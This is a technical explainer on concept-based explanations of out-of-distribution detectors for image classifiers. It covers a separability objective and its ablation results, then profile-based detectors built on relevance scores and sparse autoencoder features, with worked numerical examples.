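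Concept separability is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of the inverse of the first matrix times the second:

$$J_{\text{sep}} = \text{tr}\big(S_w^{-1} S_b\big) = (\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}})^T S_w^{-1} (\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}}).$$

With a single concept, separability is the squared distance between the group means divided by the total squared deviation within the groups. Suppose two accepted inputs score 4 and 6, and two flagged inputs score 1 and 3. The means are 5 and 2, so the between-group scatter is $3^2 = 9$. Each score is 1 away from its group's mean, so the within-group scatter is $4 \times 1^2 = 4$. Separability is $9/4 = 2.25$.

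The ratio comes from Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding the direction that best separates two groups. Choi and colleagues instead adjust the concept vectors so that the scores as a whole separate well. Because $S_w$ is a sum rather than an average, separability depends on the number of inputs. If every score in the example occurred twice, the within-group scatter would be 8 and separability would fall to 1.125, although the groups would be just as distinct. Raw values are therefore comparable only between concept sets tested on the same inputs.

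With several concepts, $S_w^{-1}$ also accounts for how the scores vary together. Suppose two concepts each have a within-group scatter of 2, with an off-diagonal entry of 1.8 because their scores usually rise and fall together. Flagged inputs score 1 higher than accepted ones on the first concept and 1 lower on the second. Each concept alone has a separability of 0.5, but together they reach 10, because within either group one score rarely rises while the other falls. Someone who looked at the concepts one at a time would see two weak differences and could easily miss the combination.

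$S_w$ has an inverse only if there are enough inputs and no concept is redundant. With 100 concepts, at least 102 inputs are needed, and if two concept vectors are identical, $S_w$ has no inverse regardless of the number of inputs.

#### Groups that follow the detector's decisions

The detector's decisions define the two groups, whether or not those decisions are correct. Suppose a detector accepts 950 of 1,000 ID images and 400 of 1,000 OOD images. The flagged group then contains the remaining 50 ID and 600 OOD images. If the detector accepts a photograph of an empty sea as a dolphin, that photograph helps determine the pattern of concept scores for accepted images.

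This choice makes sense because an explanation of a detector has to cover its mistakes too. It also means that high separability doesn't show that a detector is good. For example, a detector that flagged every image with a green background could have highly separable concepts. Detection completeness uses the true origin of each input, because AUROC compares ID inputs with OOD ones. A concept set could therefore do well on only one of the two measures.

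#### Separability within a predicted class

Pooling all classes can hide important differences within a class. Dolphins should score high on a sea concept and collies low, and this ordinary variation adds to the within-group scatter. The per-class version, $J_{\text{sep}}^y$, uses only inputs that the original classifier assigns to class $y$. For the class "dolphin", it compares the accepted and flagged images that the classifier labels "dolphin". This is closer to what a user wants to know when the detector flags one of these images. But each class has fewer inputs from which to estimate the scatter, and the flagged group may be very small.

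#### The link to the Bhattacharyya distance

Choi and colleagues justify the measure partly by its connection to the Bhattacharyya distance between two probability distributions. The distance is $-\log \rho$, where the Bhattacharyya coefficient

$$\rho = \int \sqrt{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}\,dx$$

measures how much the distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$ overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. Suppose someone has to guess which distribution a value came from. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, gives a bound on the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve, known as the Bayes error:

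$$P_e \leq \sqrt{w_1 w_2}\;\rho,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of values that come from each distribution. Choi and colleagues call the distance itself an upper bound on the Bayes error, but the bound uses the coefficient. As the distance grows, the coefficient shrinks and so does the largest possible value of the Bayes error.

If both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance is $\frac{1}{8}(\mu_2 - \mu_1)^T \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_2 - \mu_1)$, which has the same form as $J_{\text{sep}}$ apart from a constant factor. In the one-concept example, two Gaussians with means 5 and 2 and a variance of 1 would have a distance of $9/8$ and a coefficient of 0.32. If the groups are equally common, the Bayes error is at most 16%. A cut-off at 3.5 achieves the actual Bayes error of 6.7%.

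Real concept scores do not fit these assumptions exactly. Each score is the largest of several absolute values, so it cannot be negative, and the two groups need not have the same spread. If flagged inputs scored either very low or very high on a concept while accepted inputs scored in the middle, the two groups could have the same mean, and $J_{\text{sep}}$ would then be zero even though the concept clearly distinguishes them.

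### The five terms of the objective

The full objective adjusts the concept vectors $C$ and the network $g$ together:

$$\max_{C,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log h_y(g(v(x)))\big] + \lambda_{\text{expl}} R(C) - \lambda_{\text{mse}} J_{\text{mse}} - \lambda_{\text{norm}} J_{\text{norm}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}} J_{\text{sep}}.$$

- **Classification likelihood.** The first term is Yeh's stand-in for completeness, the average log probability that the concept pipeline gives to the correct class $y$.
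- **Coherence regulariser.** $R(C)$ is also Yeh's. It pulls each concept vector towards its nearest patches and penalises overlap between concepts.
- **Score matching.** $J_{\text{mse}}$ is the mean squared difference between the detector's scores in the two pipelines, $(S^{\text{con}}(x) - S(x))^2$, averaged over ID images and over OOD images and then added up.
- **Activation reconstruction.** $J_{\text{norm}}$ is the mean squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations, $\|\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x)\|^2$, on ID images only.
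- **Separability.** $J_{\text{sep}}$ is the measure defined above, either for all inputs together or class by class.

The objective does not include the AUROC itself, which changes in jumps as pairs of inputs switch order. Training uses score matching instead, which is stricter because it compares the two scores for each input separately. It would penalise both the swap of A and B and the uniform shift by 3, neither of which affects the AUROC. Score matching needs OOD images as well as ID ones because $g$ could otherwise reproduce the ID scores well and distort the OOD scores.

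The reconstruction term comes from work on training a small "student" network to imitate the internal features of a larger "teacher". It addresses a gap in Yeh's objective, which requires only that the rebuilt activations lead to the correct class. Those activations can still be far from the originals, which matters because many detectors use the activations or the exact logits. But since $J_{\text{norm}}$ covers only ID images, nothing directly requires the rebuilt activations of an OOD image to resemble the originals. They could lose whatever was unusual about the image, as long as the detector's score was still correct.

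Separability is the only one of the three new terms computed from the concept scores without $g$. The other two could be small even when the scores are hard for a person to read, as long as $g$ can decode them. The separability term therefore acts directly on the concept vectors.

The weights $\lambda$ have to suit the scale of each detector's score. Choi and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{mse}}$ to 0.1 for Mahalanobis distance, 1 for energy and 10 for softmax confidence. For ODIN, a variant of softmax confidence that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, they used $10^8$. With that weight, a difference of 0.0001 between two scores adds 1 to the penalty. Although the method treats the detector as a black box, someone who applies it to a new detector first has to find a suitable weight.

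### How training proceeds

Training leaves the classifier and the detector unchanged and consists of the following steps:

1. Use validation data to set $\gamma$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.
2. Choose starting values for the concept vectors and $g$.
3. Run the training images through both pipelines and compute the first four terms.
4. Divide the ID and OOD training images into those that the original detector accepts and those that it flags, and compute the separability of their concept scores.
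5. Update the concept vectors and $g$ by gradient descent, and repeat from step 3.
6. After training, remove near-duplicate concept vectors, as in Yeh's method.

The original detector makes the decisions in step 4, so each image stays in the same group throughout training and only its concept scores change. If the concept pipeline assigned the groups instead, the method could raise separability by moving hard-to-separate images to the other group.

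Separability uses the largest score over all patches, and the maximum is not a smooth function. When two patches tie, a small change can switch which of them counts. To calculate gradients, Choi and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$\max_p |s_p| \approx \alpha \log \sum_p \exp\left(\frac{|s_p|}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $s_p$ is the concept score of patch $p$ and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. For two patches with scores of 0.80 and 0.50, the approximation gives 0.805 when $\alpha = 0.1$. Choi and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.001$, for which the result is 0.800 to many decimal places. The approximation also shares the gradient among patches that nearly tie. With $\alpha = 0.001$, patches that score 0.801 and 0.800 receive about 73% and 27% of it, whereas a patch that scores 0.50 receives practically nothing.

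### The data it needs

The method needs an ID training set with class labels and an unlabeled auxiliary OOD set. Choi and colleagues used 29,841 photographs of 50 kinds of animals as the ID set. For the OOD set, they drew 30,000 images at random from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, after excluding those that showed any of the 50 animals.

The auxiliary set also influences which concepts the method finds, because the separability term can only emphasise differences that occur among the training images. If the auxiliary photographs show streets and kitchens, the most separable concepts may be those that distinguish animals from everything else, which would do little to explain why a detector flags an unfamiliar species. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable set may be hard to obtain in some applications, and suggest generating OOD images artificially or heavily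 altering ID images instead.

### Ranking the concepts for a predicted class

A hundred concepts are too many to show a user, so the method has to select those that matter most for the class at hand. It does this with a Shapley value, as Yeh and colleagues did for classifiers, but replaces classification completeness with a per-class version of detection completeness:

$$\eta_{\text{det}}^{\,j} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}}^{\,j} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

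The AUROC in the numerator covers only inputs that the concept pipeline assigns to class $j$, while the denominator uses all inputs, so the ratio is not the share of the detector's performance that is preserved within the class. If the overall AUROC is 0.90 and the concept pipeline reaches 0.95 on inputs it labels "dolphin", the value for dolphins is $0.45/0.40 = 1.125$. But the denominator is the same for every concept, so it does not affect their ranking.

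A concept's score for class $j$ follows from the ConceptSHAP formula with $\eta_{\text{det}}^{\,j}$ in place of $\eta$. The score is still the concept's average contribution over every order in which the concepts could join the set. Suppose a detector for dolphins has two concepts, dolphin skin and the surface of the sea. The skin concept alone has a completeness of 0.6, the sea concept alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.9. Skin adds 0.6 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its score is 0.5. Sea adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its score is 0.4.

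The same concept can rank high for the classifier and low for the detector. The concept "sea" may help a classifier tell dolphins from collies, but it would not help a detector tell dolphins from pictures of an empty sea. Computing both Shapley values for one concept set shows such differences.

The per-class definition makes a concept's score harder to interpret. Removing a concept can change which inputs the concept pipeline labels "dolphin", and hence which inputs count towards the AUROC, so the score mixes the concept's effect on detection with its effect on classification. If the set of concepts is empty, every input has the same rebuilt activations and receives the same class, so the AUROC of every other class is undefined. Definitions of AUROC also differ in how they treat ties. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts a tied pair as half correct, which gives a constant score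 an AUROC of 0.5. The formula of Choi and colleagues counts tied pairs as incorrect, which would give a constant score an AUROC of 0 and make its completeness negative.

A Shapley value measures a concept's importance for a whole class and does not show whether a particular input has too much or too little of that concept. To explain a single decision, Choi and colleagues plot the input's scores on the top-ranked concepts beside the average scores of correctly accepted ID inputs from the predicted class. If the input's score for dolphin skin is far below that average, a user can see one way the image differs from a typical dolphin image. The comparison does not prove that this difference caused the detector to flag the image, because the detector never computes concept scores and the plot shows only a few concepts.

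## How completeness, separability and coherence trade off in practice

Choi and colleagues added three terms to Yeh's objective, each with its own weight, so an experiment can switch the terms on and off to measure what each one contributes. The baseline is Yeh's objective, with all three weights at zero. Choi and colleagues compared it with three other settings: score matching and reconstruction without separability, separability alone, and all three terms together.

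Choi and colleagues studied five detectors, including softmax confidence, ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The ID data were Animals with Attributes, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animals, and the classifier labelled 92.13% of the ID test images correctly. The OOD test images came from Places and SUN, which contain photographs of scenes, and Textures, which contains close-ups of surfaces. All three differ greatly from the animal photographs, so the experiment shows how well concepts explain a detector that distinguishes animals from scenes and surfaces. This is probably easier than explaining one that has to spot an unfamiliar species.

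Raw separability varies with the detector and the number of inputs, so the results give the relative increase over a reference concept set $C'$:

$$J_{\text{sep}}(C, C') = \underset{y}{\text{median}}\; \frac{J_{\text{sep}}^y(C) - J_{\text{sep}}^y(C')}{J_{\text{sep}}^y(C')}.$$

The fraction is the relative increase in separability for one predicted class $y$, and the reported figure is the median over all classes. If the accepted and flagged images classified as "dolphin" had a separability of 0.06 under the reference set and 0.15 under the new set, the value for dolphins would be 1.5.

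### What each term contributes

For Mahalanobis distance, the four settings gave these results:

| Terms added to Yeh's objective | Classification completeness | Detection completeness (Places) | Relative separability (Places) | Detection completeness (Textures) | Relative separability (Textures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.715 | 0.571 | 0.591 | 0.564 |
| Score matching and reconstruction | 0.994 | 0.950 | 1.532 | 0.938 | 2.915 |
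| Separability | 0.985 | 0.880 | 2.550 | 0.774 | 4.274 |
| All three | 0.992 | 0.961 | 2.616 | 0.949 | 4.308 |

The firmest result of the experiment is that a concept set can preserve nearly all of the classifier's accuracy and still lose much of the information the detector uses. Yeh's concepts kept 99% of the classifier's above-chance accuracy but only 71.5% of the detector's above-chance AUROC on Places. If the detector's original AUROC were 0.90, the concept pipeline would reach 0.786. The gap was similar for energy on SUN, with a classification completeness of 0.977 and a detection completeness of 0.682.

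Score matching and reconstruction recovered most of the loss. They also raised separability, although neither term measures it. This is probably because the network $g$ can give two images different detector scores only if their concept scores differ, so concepts that let $g$ copy the detector also tend to separate the two groups.

When Choi and colleagues added only the reconstruction term to Yeh's objective, the classifier's rebuilt class probabilities for individual images also came closer to the original ones, as measured by the Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Yeh's completeness does not measure this kind of improvement.

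### Whether to use every term

Choi and colleagues conclude that the full objective gives the best detection completeness in most cases. In the Mahalanobis results, it has the highest detection completeness on both test sets in the table, and its separability is at least level with that of the separability term alone. On Places, the two separability figures are 2.616 ± 0.086 and 2.550 ± 0.068, so their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

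Softmax confidence fits the same pattern. On Places, its detection completeness rose from 0.774 to 0.960 and its relative separability from 0.694 to 2.756.

The energy detector does not fit this pattern. On Places, adding the separability term to the other two lowered its detection completeness from 0.965 to 0.943 but raised relative separability from 1.266 to 1.839. The loss is small, and for a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 it would be less than 0.01 of AUROC. Still, someone who wants the most faithful copy of the energy detector is better off without the separability term, while someone who wants a visible contrast between accepted and flagged images is better off with it.

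The conflict was sharper in an earlier preprint by Choi and colleagues, which reported these results on Places:

| Terms added to Yeh's objective | Softmax: detection completeness | Softmax: relative separability | Energy: detection completeness | Energy: relative separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.849 | 0 | 0.845 | 0 |
| Score matching and reconstruction | 0.947 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.135 |
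| Separability | 0.815 | 0.412 | 0.779 | 0.422 |
| All three | 0.959 | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.365 |

Here the separability term alone made detection completeness worse than the baseline for both detectors. The concepts separated the two groups partly by losing information that $g$ needed to reconstruct the detector's score. Adding the other two terms raised completeness again but gave up some of the separability.

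The preprint also ranks the settings for energy differently. The full objective scores 0.971 in the preprint and 0.943 in the published paper, while score matching and reconstruction score 0.965 in both. The baseline changed too. For Mahalanobis distance on Places, Yeh's concepts had a detection completeness of 0.860 in the preprint and 0.715 in the published paper. The published confidence intervals for completeness are around ± 0.001, but they come from resampling the test images 200 times and leave out variation between training runs. I would not choose between two settings on a difference of 0.02.

 

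The benefit also depends on the test images. The preprint, but not the published version, included a fourth collection, iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plant and animal species. For energy, Yeh's concepts already had a detection completeness of 0.973 on iNaturalist, and the full objective only equalled it. For softmax confidence, the full objective scored slightly lower than the baseline, at 0.946 against 0.958.

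### A relative score that should start at zero

The two tables also differ in their baseline rows. If the reference set $C'$ consists of Yeh's concepts, these rows compare that set with itself, so the formula must give exactly zero. The rows are zero in the preprint, where Choi and colleagues point out that this follows from the definition. In the published version, they contain 0.571 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.694 for softmax confidence, with no explanation in the caption.

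The reference in the published tables therefore cannot be the concept set in the baseline row. It could be a different training run of Yeh's method or a different method. The figures can still be used to rank the settings for one detector and test set if every row uses the same reference, but they do not directly give the improvement over the baseline. Read literally, 2.616 means that the median class had 3.6 times the reference's separability. Relative to the baseline row, the improvement is closer to $3.616/1.571 = 2.3$ times, which is also approximate because the ratio of two medians generally differs from the median of the ratios.

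### What separability costs in coherence

A concept also has to mean something to the person reading the explanation. Choi and colleagues measured coherence as the average inner product between a concept vector and its nearest training patches, the quantity that Yeh's regulariser rewards. They varied one weight at a time for the energy detector. A larger weight on score matching improved detection completeness without reducing coherence. A larger weight on separability reduced both, and coherence fell to 0.768 at a weight of 75.

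A small example shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose the ID patches all have the activations $(1, 0)$ and the OOD patches all have $(0.6, 0.8)$. The concept vector $(1, 0)$ matches the ID patches perfectly and gives the two groups scores of 1 and 0.6, a gap of 0.4. The vector $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives them scores of 0.8 and 0, which doubles the gap. But turning the vector away from the OOD patches also lowers its inner product with the ID patches from 1 to 0.8, so it matches less closely the patches that were supposed to show what the concept means.

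To illustrate a concept, Choi and colleagues display patches whose inner product with the concept vector exceeds 0.8, or 0.85 in some figures. When the average over the nearest patches is 0.768, many concepts will have few patches above the threshold and some may have none, so a user can hardly tell what those concepts stand for. Lowering the threshold would add patches, but they would have less in common. Two patches that each have an inner product of 0.768 with a concept vector can have an inner product as low as 0.18 with each other, so the network may represent them as almost unrelated.

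The ablation kept the coherence weight at 10 throughout, so it does not show whether raising the coherence and separability weights together would help. The main experiments used a separability weight of 50.

Too little separability also makes an explanation hard to use. For images that the classifier labelled "giraffe", Choi and colleagues plotted the average scores of accepted and flagged images on the ten most important concepts. With Yeh's concepts, which had a separability of 0.059 for this class, the two plots looked much the same. With concepts from the full objective, which reached 0.098, the difference was easy to see. This is one class and the researchers' own judgement, but it suggests that a moderate increase in separability can make the difference between accepted and flagged images visible in a bar chart.

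### More concepts, and different ones

Every run began with 100 concept vectors. After Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates, 44 were left for Yeh's method and all 100 for theirs. In another comparison, with the separability weight at zero, 53 were left for Yeh's method and 78 for theirs. Score matching and reconstruction therefore reduce duplication even without the separability term, presumably because reconstructing the activations takes more directions than predicting one of 50 classes.

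This makes completeness harder to compare, since 44 distinct vectors carry less information than 100 almost regardless of how they are trained. Part of the gain in detection completeness may come from having more directions rather than better ones. Increasing the overlap penalty in Yeh's objective until it also kept about 100 distinct vectors would help separate these two effects.

The new concepts also changed the Shapley rankings. For images labelled "buffalo", three of Yeh's concepts were among the most important for both the classifier and the energy detector, whereas the top-ranked new concepts differed between the two. If the objective used to learn concepts considers only the classifier, the detector has to be explained with the concepts the classifier needed, and a user could easily conclude that both rely on the same evidence.

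The concepts are less specific to one detector than the objective might suggest. In the preprint, Choi and colleagues took the concepts they had trained for energy and used them to explain the other detectors on Places:

| Detector | Completeness with its own concepts | Completeness with energy's concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.959 | 0.956 |
| ODIN | 0.973 | 0.954 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.954 |

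This is convenient for anyone who runs several detectors but can train only one concept set. On Textures, the concepts trained for Energy separated ODIN's accepted and flagged images better than any set trained for ODIN, with a relative separability of 0.862 against 0.414 at best. Training for a particular detector evidently does not find the most separable concepts for it. Since one set works almost equally well for four detectors, high completeness is also weak evidence that the concepts capture anything specific to a given detector.

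### Collies, fur and a horse

Choi and colleagues compared images that the classifier had labelled "collie" with the average concept scores of normal collie images. The detector accepted one image that came from Places. Choi and colleagues attribute this error to the image's dog-like fur and its concept scores, which resembled those of real collies. An energy or softmax score alone would only have shown the user that the image looked familiar. The explanation also gives a reason to question whether accepting the image was an error. Places is organised by scene, so all its photographs count as OOD here, whatever they show. If an image does contain dog-like fur, accepting it is more understandable than accepting a photograph of an empty car park.

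The other case is a horse that the classifier mistook for a collie. Horses are among the 50 classes, so the image is ID, and flagging it would count against the detector in the AUROC. A flag would still be useful, because the predicted label is wrong. However, the explanation compares the image only with the profile of the predicted class, so it can show that the image is unusual for a collie but not that it is typical of a horse. To see that, a user would also have to look at the horse profile, and the method gives them no particular reason to do so.

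These comparisons are correlational, so Choi and colleagues also changed the concept scores directly. They took images that the softmax detector had wrongly flagged as OOD or accepted as ID, and replaced their scores on the top-ranked concepts with scores typical of the correct group. The more concepts they replaced, the better the rebuilt detector in the concept pipeline performed, which shows that the top-ranked concepts influence it. But choosing the replacement scores requires knowing whether each image is ID or OOD, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. Replacing the same number of low-ranked concepts would be a fairer test of the ranking, though both versions test only the rebuilt detector, not the original.

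### The choice of unfamiliar images

Choi and colleagues suggested substitutes for applications that lack a suitable auxiliary OOD set, and tested one of them on the energy detector. They replaced MS-COCO with heavily altered copies of the ID training photographs, which are much closer to the ID data than MS-COCO images are.

The substitute worked nearly as well on the measures the researchers cared about most. On Places, detection completeness was 0.940, compared with 0.943 for MS-COCO, and relative separability was 1.746, compared with 1.839. On SUN, detection completeness was 0.941 with either set. Classification completeness fell more, from 0.984 to 0.955. For a classifier with 92% accuracy, that drop lowers the concept pipeline's accuracy by about a further 2.6 percentage points.

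However, similar scores do not guarantee similar explanations, and Choi and colleagues leave comparing the explanations to future work. There is reason to expect differences. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy (2023) explained the same model with the same method but different probe datasets, the images from which the method derives its explanation. The explanation of a hockey arena consisted of grandstand, goal, ice rink and skateboard with one dataset, but plaything and road with another.

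With street scenes as the auxiliary images, a concept for grass could separate accepted from flagged inputs about as well as a concept for fur. Images that share their backgrounds with the ID data would make a harder test. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) uses ID photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, and OOD photographs of the land or water alone. Auxiliary photographs of empty meadows and open sea would provide a similar test for the 50 animals, since only concepts that describe the animal could then separate the two groups.

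## Detectors that compare an input with the concept profile of its class

Choi and colleagues plotted an input's concept scores beside the averages for its predicted class, but only to explain another detector's decision. Several later detectors use this kind of comparison to make the decision. For each class, they store a profile, which is the average concept scores or feature activations of ID inputs in that class. They then measure how much a new input's concepts differ from the profile of its predicted class. A photograph that the classifier labels "flamingo" is suspect if the concepts usual for flamingos are weak, or if unusual ones are strong.

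The profiles come from ID data alone, so nobody has to choose an auxiliary set of OOD images. The decision and its explanation also use the same numbers, so there is no need for a second network that imitates the detector. But the detector compares each input with the profile of its predicted class, so it may flag an ID image that the classifier mislabels, such as a horse mistaken for a collie.

### Profiles of relevance

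Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues proposed an early version of the idea in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2024). They treat each neuron in a layer as a concept and record how relevant it was to a prediction, rather than how active it was. A neuron for water may be active whenever a photograph shows a lake, but it is relevant to the prediction "flamingo" only if it changes the logit for flamingo. They measure relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the logit one layer at a time and divides the logit among the neurons in proportion to their contributions.

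One method fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the concept relevance scores of each class's training images. A mixture allows for several typical cases, such as flamingos standing in water and flamingos seen from close up. A new input's score is its log-likelihood under the mixture for its predicted class. To explain a low score, the method lists the concepts whose relevance is far above or below the centre of the nearest Gaussian. For one flamingo photograph, the network relied more than usual on water and less than usual on the colour red.

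*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* tests the method as an OOD detector with a single Gaussian per class. Across three networks that classify 200 species of birds and four sets of OOD images, the method's average AUROC was 0.980, compared with 0.920 for softmax confidence, 0.874 for energy and 0.808 for Mahalanobis distance. Much of the lead over energy comes from one network, on which energy fell below chance for one of the OOD sets. On the other two networks, the method averaged 0.985 and energy 0.957. In the appendix to the 2023 preprint, energy did better in two other cases, with 0.895 against 0.872 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 against 0.991 on 50 ImageNet classes.

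In a harder test, the detector had to distinguish eight known kinds of animals from five unknown kinds in the same family, such as terriers. Relevance scores gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.83, depending on the network, while plain activations gave 0.54 to 0.61. Much of a neuron's activation evidently has no bearing on the predicted class.

Dreyer and colleagues also used the profiles to explain why the detector wrongly accepted a blurred OOD photograph that the classifier labelled "Windsor tie". A neuron for blur was highly relevant both to this prediction and to typical images of the class, because many of the training photographs of Windsor ties are low-resolution. A profile includes any flaws that a class's training images share, so an OOD input with the same flaws can match it.

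### Class Activation Profiles

The detectors of 2026 return to activations, but they use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of single neurons. The 2025 paper *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* had already found that such features can be used for OOD detection. In April 2026, Oh and colleagues built a detector around them that works on a vision transformer. This kind of network divides an image into patches and processes them together with a summary token, a list of 768 numbers that collects information about the whole image. The detector uses only the summary token:

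1. Train a top-$k$ SAE on the summary tokens of the ID training images. The SAE has 7,680 features, of which at most 128 are active for any image.
2. For each class, average every feature's activation over the training images. The result is the Class Activation Profile.
3. Select the class's core features, which are the 15% with the highest averages. This leaves 1,152 features.
4. Divide the core features' averages by their sum to get a normalised profile $Q$, whose entries add up to 1. For a new input, take its activations on the core features of the predicted class and normalise them in the same way to get $P$.
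5. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, and flag the input if the divergence is too high.

The divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where $L$ is the number of core features. It is zero if the two profiles are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a class has only three core features, with the profile $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. An input with the profile $(0.55, 0.35, 0.10)$ has a divergence of $-0.048 + 0.054 + 0 \approx 0.006$. An input with the nearly flat profile $(0.34, 0.33, 0.33)$ has a divergence of $-0.193 + 0.031 + 0.394 \approx 0.23$. The largest term in the second sum comes from the third feature, which accounts for 33% of the input's activation but normally accounts for 10%.

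Oh and colleagues chose this score because they found that OOD images activate the core features of their predicted class more weakly and more evenly than ID images do, so the strongest features of the class no longer stand out. Normalisation removes the difference in strength but keeps the difference in evenness. An input that activated every core feature at a tenth of the usual strength would therefore have a divergence of zero.

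Scores as low as 0.006 can't occur in practice. An image has at most 128 active features, so at least 1,024 of the 1,152 core features are inactive. If the active features account for half of the class profile's total, the divergence is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however well they match the profile. The profile averages many images that each use different features, so no single image matches it closely. The detector therefore has to separate moderate mismatches from large ones.

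The profiles seem to capture what a class is about. The profiles of Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies have a cosine similarity of 0.939, those of bathtubs and tubs 0.914, and those of Shih-Tzus and passenger cars only 0.032. However, if two breeds of dog have nearly the same profile, an unfamiliar breed that looks like a husky may match the husky profile just as well.

#### Results and their limits

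With ImageNet as the ID data, the detector averaged an FPR95 of 40.96% and an AUROC of 0.873 over five OOD test sets. Its FPR95 was the lowest in the main comparison. Relative Mahalanobis distance had the next lowest, at 43.40%, but its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.876.

The averages combine very different results. The detector accepted 17.8% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but 82.4% of those from SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet. Other detectors also did badly on SSB-Hard, all accepting more than 82% of its images.

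The headline figure may be a little optimistic. Oh and colleagues compared twelve combinations of dictionary size and $k$, and the one they selected had the lowest overall FPR95, apparently on the same test sets. The detector's lead was also smaller on Swin-T, another vision transformer, where its FPR95 was 43.6%, against 43.9% for relative Mahalanobis distance. When the ID data was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, three older methods had a lower FPR95 than the new detector's 45.4%. The lowest was 40.2%, from ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the activations that lies outside the main directions of the ID data.

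Training the detector's SAE took only about 17 minutes on one graphics card. But the explanation it gives is incomplete, because Oh and colleagues did not examine what individual features represent. A user could learn that a photograph labelled "plant pot" activates the class's main feature unusually weakly, but not whether that feature represents clay, leaves or a round rim.

### Comparing several layers

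By the final layer, the summary token may no longer contain the information that a detector needs. Training rewards a classifier for giving a blurred dog and a sharp dog the same label, so later layers can discard the blur. Karmacharya and colleagues found signs of this in a vision transformer when they plotted the SAE features of ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photographs in two dimensions. The two groups largely overlapped at the final layer but were easier to tell apart at layers 4 and 7, where the corrupted images clustered by type of corruption.

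Their detector, SAID (July 2026), therefore trains a separate top-$k$ SAE at each of four layers. For every class $c$ and layer $l$, it stores the mean feature activations $\mu_{c,l}$ of the training images. A new input with predicted class $\hat{c}$ and feature activations $z_l$ gets one score per layer, the cosine similarity to the mean, and the detector averages these scores:

$$s_l(x) = \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat{c},l}\|}, \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} s_l(x),$$

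where $L$ is the set of layers. A high score means that the input resembles its class, so the detector flags inputs whose score falls below a threshold.

In the example with the class profile $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the well-matched input has a cosine similarity of 0.995 and the flat one 0.858. Cosine similarity, like the normalised divergence, ignores the overall strength of the activations. But SAID uses all the features, including those that are unusual for the class. Suppose the well-matched input also activates, at a strength of 1, a fourth feature that is always inactive in the class. The cosine similarity drops from 0.995 to 0.548, while the divergence of Oh and colleagues stays at 0.006 because the fourth feature isn't among the core features. SAID can therefore respond to a familiar feature that is unusual for the class, such as a strong keyboard feature in an image labelled "flamingo".

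The two scores can also lead to different explanations of the same input, both of them true. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per feature. For an input that matches the class profile exactly, the three terms are 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. For the flat input, they are 0.521, 0.253 and 0.084, so the similarity falls because the first feature is too weak, whereas the divergence is high mainly because the third feature is too strong.

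#### Which comparison works better

The evidence on cosine similarity is mixed. When Oh and colleagues tried it with their own profiles, the average FPR95 rose from 41.0% to 57.5%, but Karmacharya and colleagues found that it was the best of the measures they tried.

One possible reason is that the SAEs differ in how sparse they are. In the first detector, an image activates at most 1.7% of the features. In SAID's two later layers, it activates up to 384 of 2,048, or 19%. When very few features are active, even images of the same class share few of them. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an SAE with 32 active features per image and found that a typical pair of images from the same class shared only about five. This may make the cosine similarity between an ID image and its class average low and erratic. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the detectors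 differ in other ways too.

SAID's accuracy improved as $k$ increased, and levelled off only beyond 448 active features. This conflicts with interpretability, because sparsity was supposed to make the codes readable. A person can hardly look through a list of 384 active features as they could a list of ten.

Karmacharya and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the layers, such as giving later layers more weight or using only the lowest of the four similarities. Some of these did better than the plain average on one type of shift. But choosing among them requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect, so they kept the plain average.

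### How SAID compares with older detectors

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID against seven older detectors on eight test sets with semantic shift. On the vision transformer, SAID had the best averages, with an AUROC of 0.924 and an FPR95 of 26.4%. Among the older detectors, Mahalanobis distance had the best average AUROC, 0.894, and a method that compares an input's activations with a stored pattern for each class had the best average FPR95, 33.9%. However, ViM did better than SAID on iNaturalist, accepting 11.6% of the images compared with SAID's 15.2%, and relative Mahalanobis distance was slightly better on NINCO, another set with classes close to those of ImageNet.

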